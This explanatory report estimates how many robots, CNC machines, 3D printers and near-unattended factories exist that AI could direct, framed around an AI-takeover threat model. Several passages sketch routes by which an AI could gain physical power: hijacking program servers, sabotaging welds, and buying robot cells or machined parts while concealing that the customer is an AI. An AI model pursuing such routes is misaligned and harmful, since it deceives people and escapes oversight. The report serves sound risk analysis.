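# The stock of robots, automated factories and drones that AI could direct, 2024–2026

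## What counts as a machine that AI could direct

An AI system is software, so it affects the physical world through people who act on its output or machines that carry out its commands. Such machines include robot arms in factories, computer-controlled machine tools, humanoid robots, warehouse vehicles, robotaxis, cars that take updates over the internet, driverless trucks in mines, farm machinery, and civilian and military drones. Different organizations count different fleets, by different rules. Industrial robots are among the best documented. *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026), from the industry's trade body, the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), put the number at work in factories in 2025 at five million.

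The number of machines that AI could direct matters to a dispute about how far a hostile AI could get. Some argue that an AI without machines of its own depends on people for every physical act. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, listed four things an AI would need to cause human extinction: the objective itself, control over key physical systems such as chemical plants, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding its actions, and the ability to survive without human support. The RAND team concluded that an AI lacking any of the four would fail. Others think dependence on people is a weak barrier, because an AI could hire, persuade or deceive them. The Existential Risk Observatory replied in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that an AI already in control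 could give a small group a false reason to build weapons, and would be in no hurry. An AI might also take over existing machines. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025) compares robots to arms and legs for which AI could become the brain. It warns that millions of them may be "a software update away" from serving an adversary, though it expects the benefits of robots to outweigh the risks in most contexts. This is compatible with Vermeer's list, since the number of machines and how open they are to outsiders affect whether an AI could gain the control of physical systems it would need.

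### The terms

An actuator is a part, such as a motor, valve or brake, that turns a signal into movement or force. *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2025), a draft standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), describes it as a power mechanism that converts electrical, hydraulic, pneumatic or other energy into robot motion. People also use the word loosely for a whole machine under software control.

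The IFR uses "industrial robot" more narrowly than everyday speech does. It takes its definition from the 2021 edition of the ISO vocabulary, which Müller (2025) explains term by term in *World Robotics 2025*. The standard defines an industrial robot as an "automatically controlled, reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator, programmable in three or more axes", either fixed in place or mounted on a mobile platform, and used for automation in an industrial environment. A manipulator is a chain of segments that turn or slide against one another, excluding the tool at its end, such as a gripper or welding gun. Each axis is a direction in which the robot can turn or slide. Automatic control means that the arm follows a stored program rather than a person with a joystick. "Reprogrammable" means that its motions can be changed without mechanical alteration, and "multipurpose" means that it can be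 adapted to a different application with some mechanical alteration.

The IFR's count leaves out handling equipment that belongs to one machine and runs from that machine's controller, such as machine-tool loaders, devices that place components on circuit boards, and automated storage and retrieval systems. It does include any arm with its own controller, even one that serves a single machine, so the robots that handle silicon wafers in chip plants are counted. These boundaries suit an industry measuring its market, but they have little to do with whether software can command a machine. The number of software-driven machines in factories is therefore higher than five million.

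A professional service robot does commercial work such as moving goods, cleaning or carrying food. It may do that work in a factory, because the 2021 edition of the ISO vocabulary dropped the 2012 edition's restriction that kept service robots out of industrial automation. The IFR's *World Robotics* volume on service robots classes a robot as professional if it needs a trained operator and as consumer if, like a household floor cleaner, it does not. Wheeled robots that carry goods around a warehouse or factory count as service robots, since they usually have no arm. If a maker mounts an arm on one, the IFR counts the arm as an industrial robot and the vehicle as a service robot, so a single machine appears in two sets of statistics. The IFR excludes military machines and self-driving passenger vehicles, and it generally excludes drones.

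The ISO definition also leaves out most machines that a person steers by remote control, because it requires a robot to have some autonomy and calls a machine without it a "robotic device". That exclusion is awkward for this report because some of these machines could take commands from an AI. For example, a pipe-inspection crawler that a worker drives with a joystick has no autonomy, but it already has a link that could carry those commands.

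A remote command is an instruction sent over a network that changes what a machine physically does. It can be as coarse as a new destination or as fine as the angle of one joint. Teleoperation uses fine commands. ISO defines it as real-time control of a robot's motion by a human at a remote site, and gives bomb disposal, underwater inspection and surgery as examples. Although the definition requires a human, a program able to send the same signals would produce the same motion.

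Under remote assistance, the machine still controls its own movements. BSI (2023), the British standards body, defines remote assistance for vehicles as information or advice from beyond line of sight, and excludes both driving and any immediate safety-critical intervention. AVSC (2023), a consortium on automated-vehicle safety, describes a practice in which a driverless vehicle that meets a situation beyond its design brings itself to a low-risk condition and can request guidance from a human, who might suggest a path or identify an object. A remote driver has much more power and, under an earlier BSI definition, drives in real time and may overrule the automated system. An intruder at a remote driving station would therefore control the steering and brakes, while one at an assistance desk could mislead a car that still monitors the road itself.

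### Three meanings of "could direct"

The claim that AI could direct a machine may mean that the machine accepts software commands, that an AI is competent to issue useful ones, or that an AI has the access to issue them. For example, a welding arm in a car-parts plant may accept software commands, but an AI outside the plant cannot send them if the arm's controller is on an isolated network.

The arm accepts software commands. In automatic mode it executes its task program, the set of instructions for a particular job. An engineer can enter that program through a teach pendant, a hand-held unit wired to the controller, or write it off-line on a separate computer and load it later. The arm would run a file written by an AI just as it runs one written by the engineer. By definition, every industrial robot can be directed in this sense.

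An AI's competence is a separate question. A useful welding program must move the gun to the right points on a part held in a particular fixture, at the right angle and speed, without hitting anything. An AI that knew the programming language but not the layout of the cell might write valid code that drove the arm into the fixture. Researchers can measure this skill, and it can improve without any change to the hardware, so an arm installed in 2015 becomes easier for AI to use as models get better.

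An AI outside the plant cannot reach a controller on an isolated network, however good its welding programs are, unless somebody carries the file in or plugs in a cable. Even an AI on the network might not be able to move the robot. The ISO draft describes a "single point of control", under which only one source can start the robot moving and no other source can override it, so a technician who holds control through the pendant shuts out commands from elsewhere. The plant's engineers can change the task program, but usually only the manufacturer can modify the underlying control program after installation, and that program sets what the arm is capable of.

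People can also give an AI this access unintentionally. If a technician asks an AI system for a welding program, checks it briefly and loads it, the AI has directed the robot arm, even though no remote command crossed the network boundary. One could cite this case as proof either that the AI still needs people or that needing them is not much of an obstacle.

The three meanings require different evidence. Counts of machines are relevant to the first, tests of AI systems to the second, and facts about networks, passwords and company control to the third. The claim "AI could direct five million robots" is true if it means only that five million robots run on software, but the count alone does not support a stronger claim.

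### Stock and flow

Operational stock is the estimated number of machines in use on a given date. Installations are machines put into service during a period, usually a year, and shipments are machines that makers sent out during that period.

Shipments also differ from installations. The IFR asks suppliers for installations but accepts shipments, because suppliers often know only when a robot left their premises. The robot may then spend months in transit, in storage, or with a system integrator, a firm that builds robots into complete production systems, so it may be counted a year before it goes into service. A reseller may also export it without the maker's knowledge, in which case it is counted in the wrong country.

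For some fleets, the headline figure covers only annual sales or shipments, not the number of machines in use. IFR's *Press Releases* (2026) report that almost 250,000 professional service robots were shipped in 2025, up 24%, which implies roughly 200,000 in 2024. Estimating how many are working today requires an assumption about how long they last. The same is true of the RAND paper on robots, whose worldwide total is based partly on sales of autonomous vehicles and drones.

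Müller puts the stock of industrial robots at 4,663,698 in 2024, with 542,076 installed that year. The IFR reported that installations rose by 11% in 2025 and the stock by 9%.

| | Industrial robots |
|---|---|
| In use at the end of 2024 | 4,663,698 |
| Installed in 2025 (11% more than in 2024) | about 602,000 |
| Total if none had retired | about 5,265,000 |
| Stock at the end of 2025 (9% growth) | about 5,083,000 |
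| Implied retirements | about 182,000 |

The 9% is rounded, so the true gap could be anywhere from about 160,000 to 205,000. A stock slightly above five million also fits The Express Tribune's *Industrial robots working in factories surpass 5M worldwide* (2026).

The 180,000 or so retirements are an estimate. Outside Japan, where the national robot association calculates its own figure, the IFR assumes that every robot works for exactly 12 years, so the stock is the sum of the last 12 years' installations. The stock at the end of 2024 included robots installed from 2013 to 2024, and a year later those from 2013 had dropped out. *Robots Grow in Numbers*, from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), puts sales in 2013 at 178,132, almost exactly the number of retirements in the table. The same rule also gives a total close to the published stock. Müller's regional installation figures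 for 2014 to 2024, added to the 2013 sales, come to about 4.63 million, which is within 1% of it.

A pilot study with major manufacturers in 2000 suggested that robots' true average service life might be closer to 15 years than the assumed 12. Owners in Germany and the United States can write robots off for tax in five or six years, but they can also refurbish them and keep them long after that. Cheap robots, a growing part of the market, probably last less than five years. Müller considers a full observation of the actual stock unfeasible for the foreseeable future, so the 12-year assumption remains in use.

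The total is not very sensitive to the assumed service life. A 15-year life would add the robots installed in 2011, 2012 and 2013. Those from 2012 and 2013 alone number about 337,000, enough to lift the 2025 stock above 5.4 million. A ten-year life would remove the robots installed in 2014 and 2015, about 460,000, and leave about 4.6 million. Five million is probably right to within about half a million, unless cheap, short-lived robots have become a large share of the total. The figure does not show how many robots are idle, because a robot installed in 2018 in a factory that has since closed stays in the count until 2029.

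### Five questions for each fleet

A floor cleaner and a mining truck each add one to a total, so this report uses five questions, as well as counts, to compare fleets.

1. How many machines exist? The best answer is an operational stock. Where there is none, sales figures and a stated lifetime have to do.
2. What physical work can they do? This covers strength, reach, mobility and dexterity, and also how far a machine can depart from the task its owner bought it for. An arm bolted to the floor can work only on what comes within its reach.
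3. Can anyone command them remotely, and who? It may be the owner, the maker, or whoever runs the fleet-management platform, the central software that assigns work to many machines and often updates them. A thousand machines behind one platform present a different problem from a thousand machines on a thousand isolated networks.
4. What human help do they need? Some need a person to load parts, clear jams, charge batteries or make repairs. Others call for remote assistance when they get stuck. A fleet that stops within hours of its attendants leaving gives an AI little independence from people.
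5. How fast does the fleet grow? The convenient measure is doubling time, the time a quantity takes to double at its present rate. At 9% a year the stock of industrial robots would double in about eight years. That rate depends on the 12-year rule as much as the stock does. The IFR forecasts 806,000 installations in 2029, a third more than in 2025, but in that year the rule will also retire the robots of 2017, about 390,000 of them. The stock would then grow by little more than 410,000 machines, slightly fewer than it gained in 2025.

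## Industrial robots in factories

Five million industrial robots were in use at the end of 2025, more than double the number seven years earlier, according to the IFR. Factories installed roughly 602,000 robots that year, including 354,000 (59%) in China. The IFR forecasts 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029.

All of the 11% growth in annual installations in 2025 came from China, which installed 59,000 more robots than in 2024. The rest of the world installed about 247,000 in both years. The United States, India and Brazil bought more, but Japan bought 19% fewer. Installations in the European Union fell by 11% (Popa, 2026, *Europe is moving ahead more slowly*).

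The most recent stock figures for most countries are for the end of 2024. In the table below, the figures for China and Japan come from Müller, and the US figure comes from the IFR's *U.S. Lags China in Factory Robot Deployment by 5 to 1 Ratio* (2025). The figures for South Korea and Germany are calculated from percentages in Scheuter's *Foreword* (2025) to the same volume of statistics. The EU figure is for 2025 and comes from the IFR's *European Union's Industrial Robot Stock Hits Record 700,000 Units* (2026).

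| | In use, end of 2024 | Share of world stock | Installed in 2024 | Installed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 4,663,698 | 100% | 542,076 | about 602,000 |
| China | 2,027,190 | 43% | 295,045 | 354,000 |
| Japan | 450,530 | 10% | 44,453 | 36,219 |
| United States | 393,700 | 8% | 34,164 | about 38,500 |
| South Korea | about 390,000 | 8% | 30,596 | about 30,000 |
| Germany | about 280,000 | 6% | 26,982 | just under 25,000 |
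| EU, including Germany | over 700,000 (2025) | about 14% (2025) | 67,819 | about 60,000 |

The IFR assumes that a robot stays in use for 12 years, so China's stock in 2025 gained the 354,000 new robots and lost those installed in 2013. The whole world bought only about 178,000 robots in 2013, so China must have had at least 2.2 million by the end of 2025, and probably had about 2.3 million.

People still greatly outnumber robots in manufacturing. The IFR (2026) puts the world average at 152 robots per 10,000 employees, or one robot for about 66 employees. The Robot Report, a trade publication, reports 166 per 10,000 for China, a figure based on updated Chinese labour statistics.

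### What the arms do

Electronics makers bought 24% of the robots installed worldwide in 2024, the car industry 23%, and the metal and machinery industry 16%, according to Müller. Plastics and chemicals took 5%, and food and drink 4%. The customer's industry is unknown for another 14%, so the true shares could be somewhat higher.

The industries that install the most robots differ between countries. Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) reports that Chinese electronics makers installed 96,400 robots in 2025, or 27% of the country's total. The car industry installed 78,900, and the metal and machinery industry installed 78,700, 44% more than the year before. In the United States, the car industry still installs the most robots. It accounted for 13,500 of about 38,000 in the preliminary figures of the IFR's *US Robot Industry Returns to Double Digit Growth*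 (2026), although the food industry and businesses outside manufacturing drove that year's growth.

Car-body plants need large jointed arms that can swing a heavy welding gun around a vehicle, while electronics plants use many small arms that move light parts a short distance.

The IFR also classifies robots by application. Its free summaries give installations by industry but not by application, and it sells the application tables as part of the full volume. Müller describes what each class covers. The last column of the table lists the usual tools.

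| Application | What the arm does | Usual tool |
|---|---|---|
| Handling | Loads and empties moulding machines, presses and machine tools; stacks pallets; packs goods | Gripper or suction cups |
| Welding and soldering | Moves a torch along a seam, or joins metal sheets at separate spots | Torch, spot-welding gun or laser |
| Dispensing | Sprays paint over a surface, or lays down glue or sealant | Spray gun or nozzle |
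| Processing | Cuts, grinds, mills or polishes a part | Laser, water jet or spindle |
| Assembly | Positions parts and joins them with screws, rivets or adhesive | Screwdriver, riveter or gripper |
| Clean-room work | Moves silicon wafers or display panels without contaminating them | Thin blade or vacuum holder |

In most handling work, the arm feeds a machine that does the main job. An arm that loads a press, for example, can't make anything unless the press is running. A robot's class depends on the whole installation rather than the arm alone, so an arm that uses a gripper to hold a part up to a fixed torch counts as a welding robot.

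### Putting an arm to work

A new industrial robot usually arrives as an arm, a controller and a teach pendant, with no tool or assigned task. Before it can do a job such as spot-welding car doors, someone has to build a production cell around it, usually a system integrator, though large manufacturers often have their own engineers.

1. **Arm.** The integrator chooses an arm that can carry the tool and reach every weld, and bolts it to the floor.
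2. **Tool.** A spot-welding gun goes on the arm's wrist. It has two copper electrodes that squeeze the metal sheets together and pass a current through them. It needs thick power cables and usually cooling water, which the integrator routes along the arm.
3. **Fixture.** A steel frame with pins and clamps holds the door panels in the same position every time. A basic welding arm does not look for the door. It returns to stored positions, so if the door sits a centimetre to the left, every weld lands a centimetre too far to the right.
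4. **Controller.** A cabinet near the arm holds a computer and the electronics that drive the motors. The computer works out how far each joint must turn and adjusts the motors many times a second. It also exchanges signals with the plant controller, an industrial computer that coordinates the production line, so that the arm starts only after the clamps have closed.
5. **Path.** A programmer enters the position of the electrode tips relative to the wrist, and of the fixture relative to the arm's base. The programmer then moves the arm to each weld and stores the position, or takes the positions from a computer model of the door. The program also needs speeds, welding settings and points at which the arm waits for a signal.
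6. **Safety cell.** A large arm can kill a person and usually has no means of noticing one. The integrator puts a fence around it, with a switch that stops the arm if anybody opens the gate. After assessing the remaining hazards, the integrator runs the program slowly and then raises it to production speed.

Simple jobs need less setup. Müller notes that many suppliers offer arms that users can program by guiding them by hand, or provide ready-made programs online, so the user may not need an integrator. Some small arms also limit their own force and can work without a fence, although a sharp or hot tool may still require one.

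If the plant wanted the door-welding arm to pack boxes, loading a packing program might take a few minutes. But a technician would also have to replace the welding gun with a gripper, connect an air or vacuum supply, remove the fixture shaped for doors, run a conveyor through the fence to deliver boxes, and check that the new arrangement is safe.

Software can change much more within the same application. A new program can move the welds, change their order or adapt the arm to a different door that fits the same clamps. Some arms also have a tool changer, a coupling on the wrist that lets them put down one tool and pick up another from a rack. Software can then switch the arm between jobs, but only jobs for which an engineer has already supplied the tools and set up the cell.

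### Who can reach the controller

In a typical plant, the plant controller selects a program stored in the arm's controller and signals the arm to start. Servers higher up the network may schedule production and keep copies of the robot programs. An intruder on a server that distributes programs could change the work of every arm that loads from it. An intruder who reached only the plant controller could start, stop or mistime the arms, but might be limited to the programs already stored in the arms' controllers.

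Robot makers also sell monitoring services, which collect readings such as motor temperature and look for signs of wear. The IFR's *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* lists predicting failures among the uses of AI in robotics. A service that only receives data cannot move a robot arm, but one that also lets the maker's technicians log in or install software may allow them, or anyone who steals their credentials, to do so.

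Other plants keep their robots on a network with no route to the internet, and some arms are connected only to the machine beside them, by a few signal wires. The IFR classifies robots by mechanical type, country, industry and application, but not by network connection, so its statistics do not show how common each arrangement is. The five million is therefore an upper limit on the number of industrial robots that could be controlled remotely, and the real number could be far lower.

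Usually only a robot's maker can modify the control program beneath the user's task program. Chinese companies supplied 195,000, or 55%, of the robots installed in China in 2025. The United States has many integrators but few robot makers, and it imports most of its robots from Japan and Europe, according to The Robot Report's *IFR* (2025). Foreign companies are therefore best placed to change the control software of most robot arms in the United States.

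### AI in the installed stock

There are several ways to use AI in a robot cell, and each removes a different part of the work described above. In vision-guided picking, a camera shows where an object lies, and software chooses a grip and calculates a path to it. The object no longer has to be in an exact position, so a plain bin can replace a fixture. A learned control policy is a neural network, trained on demonstrations or by trial and error, that turns camera images and other sensor readings directly into movements, so nobody has to store a path. A language model can write an ordinary task program from a description of the job, which saves programming time but leaves the cell unchanged.

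The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry body, reports that robots using AI to work independently are becoming more common. Scheuter, who chairs the IFR's committee of robot suppliers, writes that AI and other software are extending automation into areas that had none, especially in small and medium-sized companies. According to the IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026), China's plan for 2026 to 2030 directs AI research towards physical uses, with robots as a main driver of growth. The plan is not evidence that these robots have been deployed.

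The IFR classifies robots by the task they perform, not by how they determine their movements. An arm that finds each item with a neural network and one that repeats a fixed path both count as packaging robots, so the IFR's application classes can't be used to count the robots that are part of this trend.

The age of the robots in use puts a rough limit on the share that have AI control. Factories installed about 1.14 million robots in 2024 and 2025 together. Even if all of them came with AI control, which is very unlikely, they would make up less than a quarter of the robots in use. For the share to be higher, some robots bought before 2024 would also need AI, either built in at the time or added since.

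### Could better software unlock the existing arms?

If programming is what limits most arms to one task, better AI could make the five million existing machines more useful. Some evidence supports this view. Müller reports that only a small share of companies use robots, and that smaller firms are often put off by the range of engineering skills robots require. System integrators can supply those skills, but they are often the bottleneck. An AI that could design a cell, write the program and find the faults would relieve some of that shortage. The IFR also expects easier programming and integration to lower the cost of deployment and open automation to new customers.

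But this evidence is mostly about companies that have not yet bought a robot. It suggests that better software would lead to more installations, but not necessarily to new uses for arms already in place. The skills Müller describes also include vision and process design, whose results are partly physical. An AI might specify the right camera and gripper in seconds, but someone would still have to make, deliver and fit them.

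Older arms have other limits that software cannot remove. Many have no camera and no sensor for the force at the tool, so an AI controlling one could read its joint angles but could not detect that it had dropped a part. Some controllers run stored programs but cannot accept a stream of new movements from an outside computer, which a learned policy usually needs. A robot needs at least six axes to place a tool at any point and angle, three for position and three for orientation. A gantry robot with three sliding axes can move a gripper within a box-shaped space but cannot tilt the gripper.

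Better software alone will therefore help some arms more than others. It should help most with handling arms that already have a camera and a general-purpose gripper, because a better model could let them pick up more kinds of objects. It should help less with welding and painting arms, because software can speed up the change to a new product but cannot provide a different tool. Most working arms are also already in use, so a factory that reassigned one would lose its current output.

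Sabotage is easier than useful work, since it needs no new tool or fixture. An AI with access to a welding arm's program could weaken the welds or drive the gun into the fixture. The harm would mostly affect the cell and the products leaving it, but weak welds might go unnoticed until the cars were on the road.

If an AI needed robots to do a different kind of work, it might do better to order new cells than to take over old ones. Some sellers have web shops, and Müller describes large integrators that order directly through a robot maker's system, under an existing contract and without a sales manager. An AI with money and a plausible company behind it could commission a cell like any other customer. People would still install the cell, but they would not need to know that the customer was an AI.

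Robots installed after 2025 will also make up much of the stock within a few years. If installations rise steadily from the IFR's forecast for 2026 to its forecast for 2029, factories will add about 2.9 million robots over those four years, while about 1.15 million older ones will drop out of the count under the 12-year rule. The stock would then be close to 6.9 million, with more than two fifths of it installed after 2025. The cameras, force sensors and network connections that buyers choose for the new robots could affect what AI can do in factories more than any software improvement for older arms.

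## Machine tools, 3D printers and factories that run unattended

Machine tools are powered machines, usually fixed to the floor, that shape metal or another solid material. They cut the gears, shafts and housings of robot arms to within a few hundredths of a millimetre. They also cut the steel moulds for plastic parts, the blades of jet engines and the components of other machine tools. Counting machine tools understates their importance, because a milling machine can make parts for almost any machine, while a welding arm adds to the output of one production line.

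According to VDW's *Marktbericht 2025* (2026), the yearly report of the German machine tool builders' association, mechanical engineering firms, which mostly build machines for other companies, bought about 27% of German machine tool output in 2025. Carmakers and their suppliers bought about 23%, down from almost half in 2017, partly because electric cars need fewer machined parts. Aerospace's share passed 10% for the first time, and arms makers are also buying more.

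### From a design file to a part

In a CNC (computer numerical control) machine tool, a computer moves the cutting tool, the workpiece or both according to a program. A CNC lathe spins the workpiece against a cutter to make round parts such as shafts. A machining centre spins the cutter instead, moves it across a clamped block, and changes cutters by itself.

The design file describes the finished shape but not how to make it. An engineer opens it in computer-aided manufacturing (CAM) software and chooses which surfaces to cut, in what order and with which tools. The software then calculates the toolpaths, the lines each cutter will follow. Rough passes remove most of the metal and a light final pass brings the surface to size. A program called a post-processor translates the toolpaths into code for one model of machine. A typical line of code, G1 X50 F200, moves the cutter in a straight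 line to the 50-millimetre mark on the X axis at 200 millimetres a minute. The machine's controller then drives the motors, much as a robot's controller does.

Like a basic welding arm, the machine depends on everything being in its programmed position. If someone enters the wrong length for a cutter, the machine may drive the cutter into the vice at full speed.

A 3D printer builds a part up in layers instead of cutting it from a larger piece. Slicing software divides a digital model into thin layers and calculates a path for each. Most cheap printers melt a plastic filament and draw each layer with a nozzle, while others harden liquid resin with light or fuse plastic powder with heat. The usual industrial method for metal is powder bed fusion. A blade spreads a very thin layer of metal powder over a plate, a laser melts the cross-section of the part, the plate drops by one layer, and the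 cycle repeats thousands of times. *Quarterly Global Industrial 3D Printer Shipments Surge* (2026), by the market research firm CONTEXT, puts this method at 81% of the industrial metal market in the first quarter of 2026. Afterwards somebody has to brush off the loose powder and saw the part from the plate. Printed metal is also rough, so a machine tool usually has to make a final cut on any surface that must fit another part.

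### How many there are

There seems to be no worldwide count of CNC machine tools like the IFR's count of robots, so the available figures cover single regions, single years or sales rather than stock. In the table below, the Japanese figure comes from *2025年数値制御（NC）工作機械生産実績等調査* (2026), the annual survey by JMTBA, Japan's machine tool builders' association. Wohlers Associates (2024), a 3D printing consultancy, estimated metal printer sales. The figure for consumer printer ownership is a consultant's estimate for Creality, a Chinese printer maker. 3D Printing Industry found the estimate in Creality's prospectus. The trade column *Asia AM Watch* is the source for Chinese exports.

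| | Number | Date | Limits of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNC machine tools in use in the EU | about 750,000 | about 2012 | Old, and from a model rather than a count |
| CNC machine tools made in Japan | 41,855 | 2025 | One country, 72 makers |
| Metal 3D printers sold worldwide | 3,793 | 2023 | One year's sales; no polymer printers |
| Industrial 3D printers shipped in China | about 6,150 | 2025 | One country |
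| Consumer 3D printers owned worldwide | 15.8 million | 2024 | Estimate for a company preparing to sell shares |
| 3D printers exported from China | 5.03 million | 2025 | Mostly desktop machines |

The EU figure is the only one in the table for the stock of CNC machines, and it is about 14 years old. At that time the EU had around 3.5 million metalworking machine tools altogether, so nearly four out of five had no computer control.

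Output gives another way to estimate the stock. The companies in the JMTBA survey made about 572,000 CNC machines from 2015 to 2025, or 52,000 a year. Japan's economy ministry, which runs its own survey, counted 45,154 in 2025, slightly more than the JMTBA did. The *Executive Summary* of a 2014 survey of machine shops puts the average age of their CNC machines at eight to ten years. If shops buy machines at a steady rate, that implies a working life of 16 to 20 years. On that basis, about 800,000 to a million Japanese-built machines are still at work around the world.

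Japan's CNC output was worth less than a tenth of the world machine tool market. VDW values China's market at €25.2 billion in 2025, around 32% of world consumption, which implies a world market of about €79 billion. Dividing that figure by the price of a Japanese machine would not give a reliable count of CNC machines, because the market includes machines without computer control. Gardner (2014), a publisher of machine tool statistics, reduced its figures for China for that reason.

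The output of FANUC, a Japanese company that makes robots and the controllers for CNC machines, also gives a rough idea of how many CNC machine tools exist. An undated article in Design World reports that FANUC produces 22,000 to 23,000 "CNC machines" a month, or about 270,000 a year. That is four times as many machine tools as the whole Japanese industry made in its best recent year, so the figure must refer to controllers. Most controllers go into a machine, and at that rate FANUC alone would equip more than a million machines in four years. The world stock of CNC machine tools is therefore probably several million, roughly the same range as industrial robots, but this is only a rough estimate.

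It is also hard to say how fast the stock is growing. Japanese output peaked at 68,030 machines in 2018 and was 38% lower in 2025, while the Chinese market grew by 5% in value that year. Individual machines are becoming more capable. Japanese makers built 12% more five-axis machining centres in 2025 than in 2024. These machines can tilt the cutter or the part to reach several sides of a block without anyone turning it over.

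Industrial and entry-level 3D printers differ widely in price and shipment trends. CONTEXT's *Quarterly Industrial 3D Printer Shipments Rebound Amid Continued Record-Breaking Entry-Level Growth* (2026) classes printers over $100,000 as industrial and those under $2,500 as entry-level. Industrial shipments fell by 3% in 2025, the fourth yearly fall in a row, while entry-level shipments rose by 26%. Industrial shipments then grew by 18% in the first quarter of 2026 compared with a year earlier, helped by demand for drone parts and for titanium phone hinges and frames.

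The industrial fleet is small. Ten years of metal printer sales at the 2023 rate would come to about 38,000 machines, and the true stock is probably lower because sales were lower in earlier years. The consumer fleet is several hundred times larger, and would double in less than four years under the forecast in Creality's prospectus of 40.4 million printers by 2029. Most consumer printers can make only small plastic parts, such as a bracket, a case or the frame of a small drone, but not an engine or a heavy gearbox. Some desktop printers already do factory work in "print farms", where owners run large numbers of cheap printers together. CONTEXT names these farms as a growing source of demand.

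### Monitoring a machine and sending it a job

The number of machine tools on a network is much less clear than the total number, and there seems to be no reliable estimate of the share connected worldwide. The JMTBA survey classifies machines by type, number of axes and customer, but not by whether they are connected. Many machines stay in use for well over a decade, so a large part of the stock was probably built before network connections became a common selling point.

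Even a reliable figure for the share of machines that are connected would not show what those connections allow. MTConnect, an open data standard for machine tools, lets other software read a machine's spindle speed, position, alarms and current job, which a small program attached to the machine publishes, but not move the machine. OPC UA, a broader industrial standard, can also let outside software change a setting or start a function, depending on which functions the maker has made available and what permissions the factory has granted. Two machines connected through OPC UA may therefore differ completely in what an intruder could do with them.

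Machining programs often reach the machines by a separate route. Each machine may load them from a workshop server, or a machinist may carry them over on a memory stick. In most small workshops, the machinist then clamps the material and presses the start button. In a more automated shop, a central controller picks the program, brings a loaded pallet to the machine and starts the cut. An intruder who took over that controller could choose what the shop made, but only from the material and with the cutters already loaded.

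### Ordering a steel bracket

An AI could buy parts without access to the machines that make them, just as it could buy a robot cell. Suppose it orders one L-shaped steel bracket with four holes through an online manufacturing service, which passes the job to a workshop. The table shows a typical sequence of steps for a single part on an ordinary three-axis machining centre.

| Step | What happens | Does it need a person? |
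|---|---|---|
| Order | The customer uploads a 3D model, chooses a steel and pays; software calculates the price | No |
| Review | The service checks for shapes that a cutter cannot reach and finds a workshop | Sometimes |
| Programming | A machinist plans the toolpaths in CAM software and simulates them | Usually |
| Loading stock | A worker saws a block from a steel bar and carries it to the machine | Yes |
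| Clamping | The worker fixes the block in a vice; a probe can then find its exact position | Yes |
| Tools | The worker fits cutters into holders, measures them and loads them; the machine swaps them during the job | Yes, beforehand |
| Cutting | The machine mills the outside and drills the holes | No |
| Second side | The worker turns the part over and clamps it again | Yes |
| Chips | Coolant and a conveyor carry away most of the metal chips; a worker clears tangles and empties the bin | From time to time |
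| Finishing | The worker removes sharp edges and may send the part for coating | Yes |
| Inspection | The worker measures the holes and the outside | Yes |
| Packing | The worker wraps the bracket and hands it to a courier | Yes |

People do nearly everything except the cutting, which the machine does. Better AI could take over the review and programming without any change to the workshop, but automating the other physical steps would require more equipment.

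Making many copies of the same part greatly reduces the human work per part. To make a thousand identical brackets, a workshop writes one program, builds one set of clamps and may put a robot beside the machine to load the blocks. Workers then fill the racks, replace worn cutters, empty the chip bins and check a sample of the parts. A workshop with several loaded pallets can let its machines run through the night. This works best for large batches of simple parts. But an AI trying to build something new would mostly need small batches of different parts, which require the most handling.

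For ordinary parts, however, needing people in the workshop may be a smaller obstacle for an AI than the table suggests, as long as it can pay and the workshops stay open. Workshops already employ people to make parts for strangers. A machinist might refuse to make an obvious weapon part, but a bracket reveals very little about the machine it is for. Small and medium-sized firms account for 63% of the value of CNC machines that Japanese makers ship within Japan, according to JMTBA. The shops in the 2014 survey used on average only 62% to 68% of their capacity, so many could have taken more work. A similar market exists for printed parts. Wohlers Associates' *New Wohlers Report 2026 Values Additive Manufacturing Market at $24.2B* (2026) puts printing services at 48% of the industry's revenue in 2025. Revenue from services grew by 15.5% that year, while revenue from printer sales grew by 3.6%.

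### Factories without workers

Some factories have automated the loading, inspection and transport as well. The best-known example is FANUC's complex in Japan, where robots build robots. *Lights-Out Manufacturing* (2021), from the American machine tool association AMT, reports that the plant builds about 50 robots every 24 hours and can run unsupervised for as long as 30 days. Machine Design's *Barely There* gives the same numbers, which it calls one estimate, and includes an interview with a FANUC executive who traces the project back to the 1980s. Fifty robots a day is about 18,000 a year. Neither account describes who supplies the parts before a 30-day run or who repairs the machines afterwards, so people may still do a good deal of work before and after each run.

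*Full Automation Using ROBOTS*, FANUC's own history of a neighbouring plant, describes more modest automation. Robots there have cut, bent, welded and painted the metal cabinets for the company's robot controllers since 2000. The first building lost time to minor stoppages and to machines waiting for parts. For a second building in 2011, FANUC changed the layout, added storage between the steps and gave the robots cameras. A third building followed in 2016, with automatic checks on bends and welds. Since 2022 the company has been renewing the first building, replacing cabled devices with wireless ones because cables cause trouble, and installing equipment that cleans the dies, the shaped tools that bend the metal. After more than two decades of work on one fairly simple product, its stated aim is still to run the equipment "for long hours with minimal staff", rather than with no staff. FANUC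 doesn't give the number of staff or hours.

Reports differ on how much work people do at Xiaomi's phone factory in Changping, Beijing. BGR's *Xiaomi's Dark Robot Factory Can Make A Phone Every Second Without People* describes a plant with no human workers on site. Duc (2026), in *Inside Xiaomi’s near-fully automated factory that assembles a smartphone in 6 seconds*, reports that people load components into the machines that fill the circuit boards and move the finished phones to the packaging equipment. SlashGear's *How Xiaomi's Dark Factory Robots Can Pump Out A Phone* also lists supervision and maintenance as human jobs, and puts automation across the whole line at 81%. When the plant opened, New Atlas (2024) described a small staff in a control room and quoted Xiaomi's chief executive, Lei Jun, as saying that "100% of the key processes are automated". Both percentages can be true if loading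 components and moving phones to packaging do not count as key processes.

The published production rates also conflict. The factory has 11 lines and can make about 10 million phones a year. All About Industries gives a rate of one phone per second, which would come to more than 31 million a year, while one every six seconds would come to about 5 million. SlashGear's calculation of one every 3.15 seconds matches the capacity. The lines run around the clock, but none of these accounts gives a period when the building is empty. Xiaomi has shown that a factory can make a complicated product with very few people on the floor, but not that it could run for a week without them.

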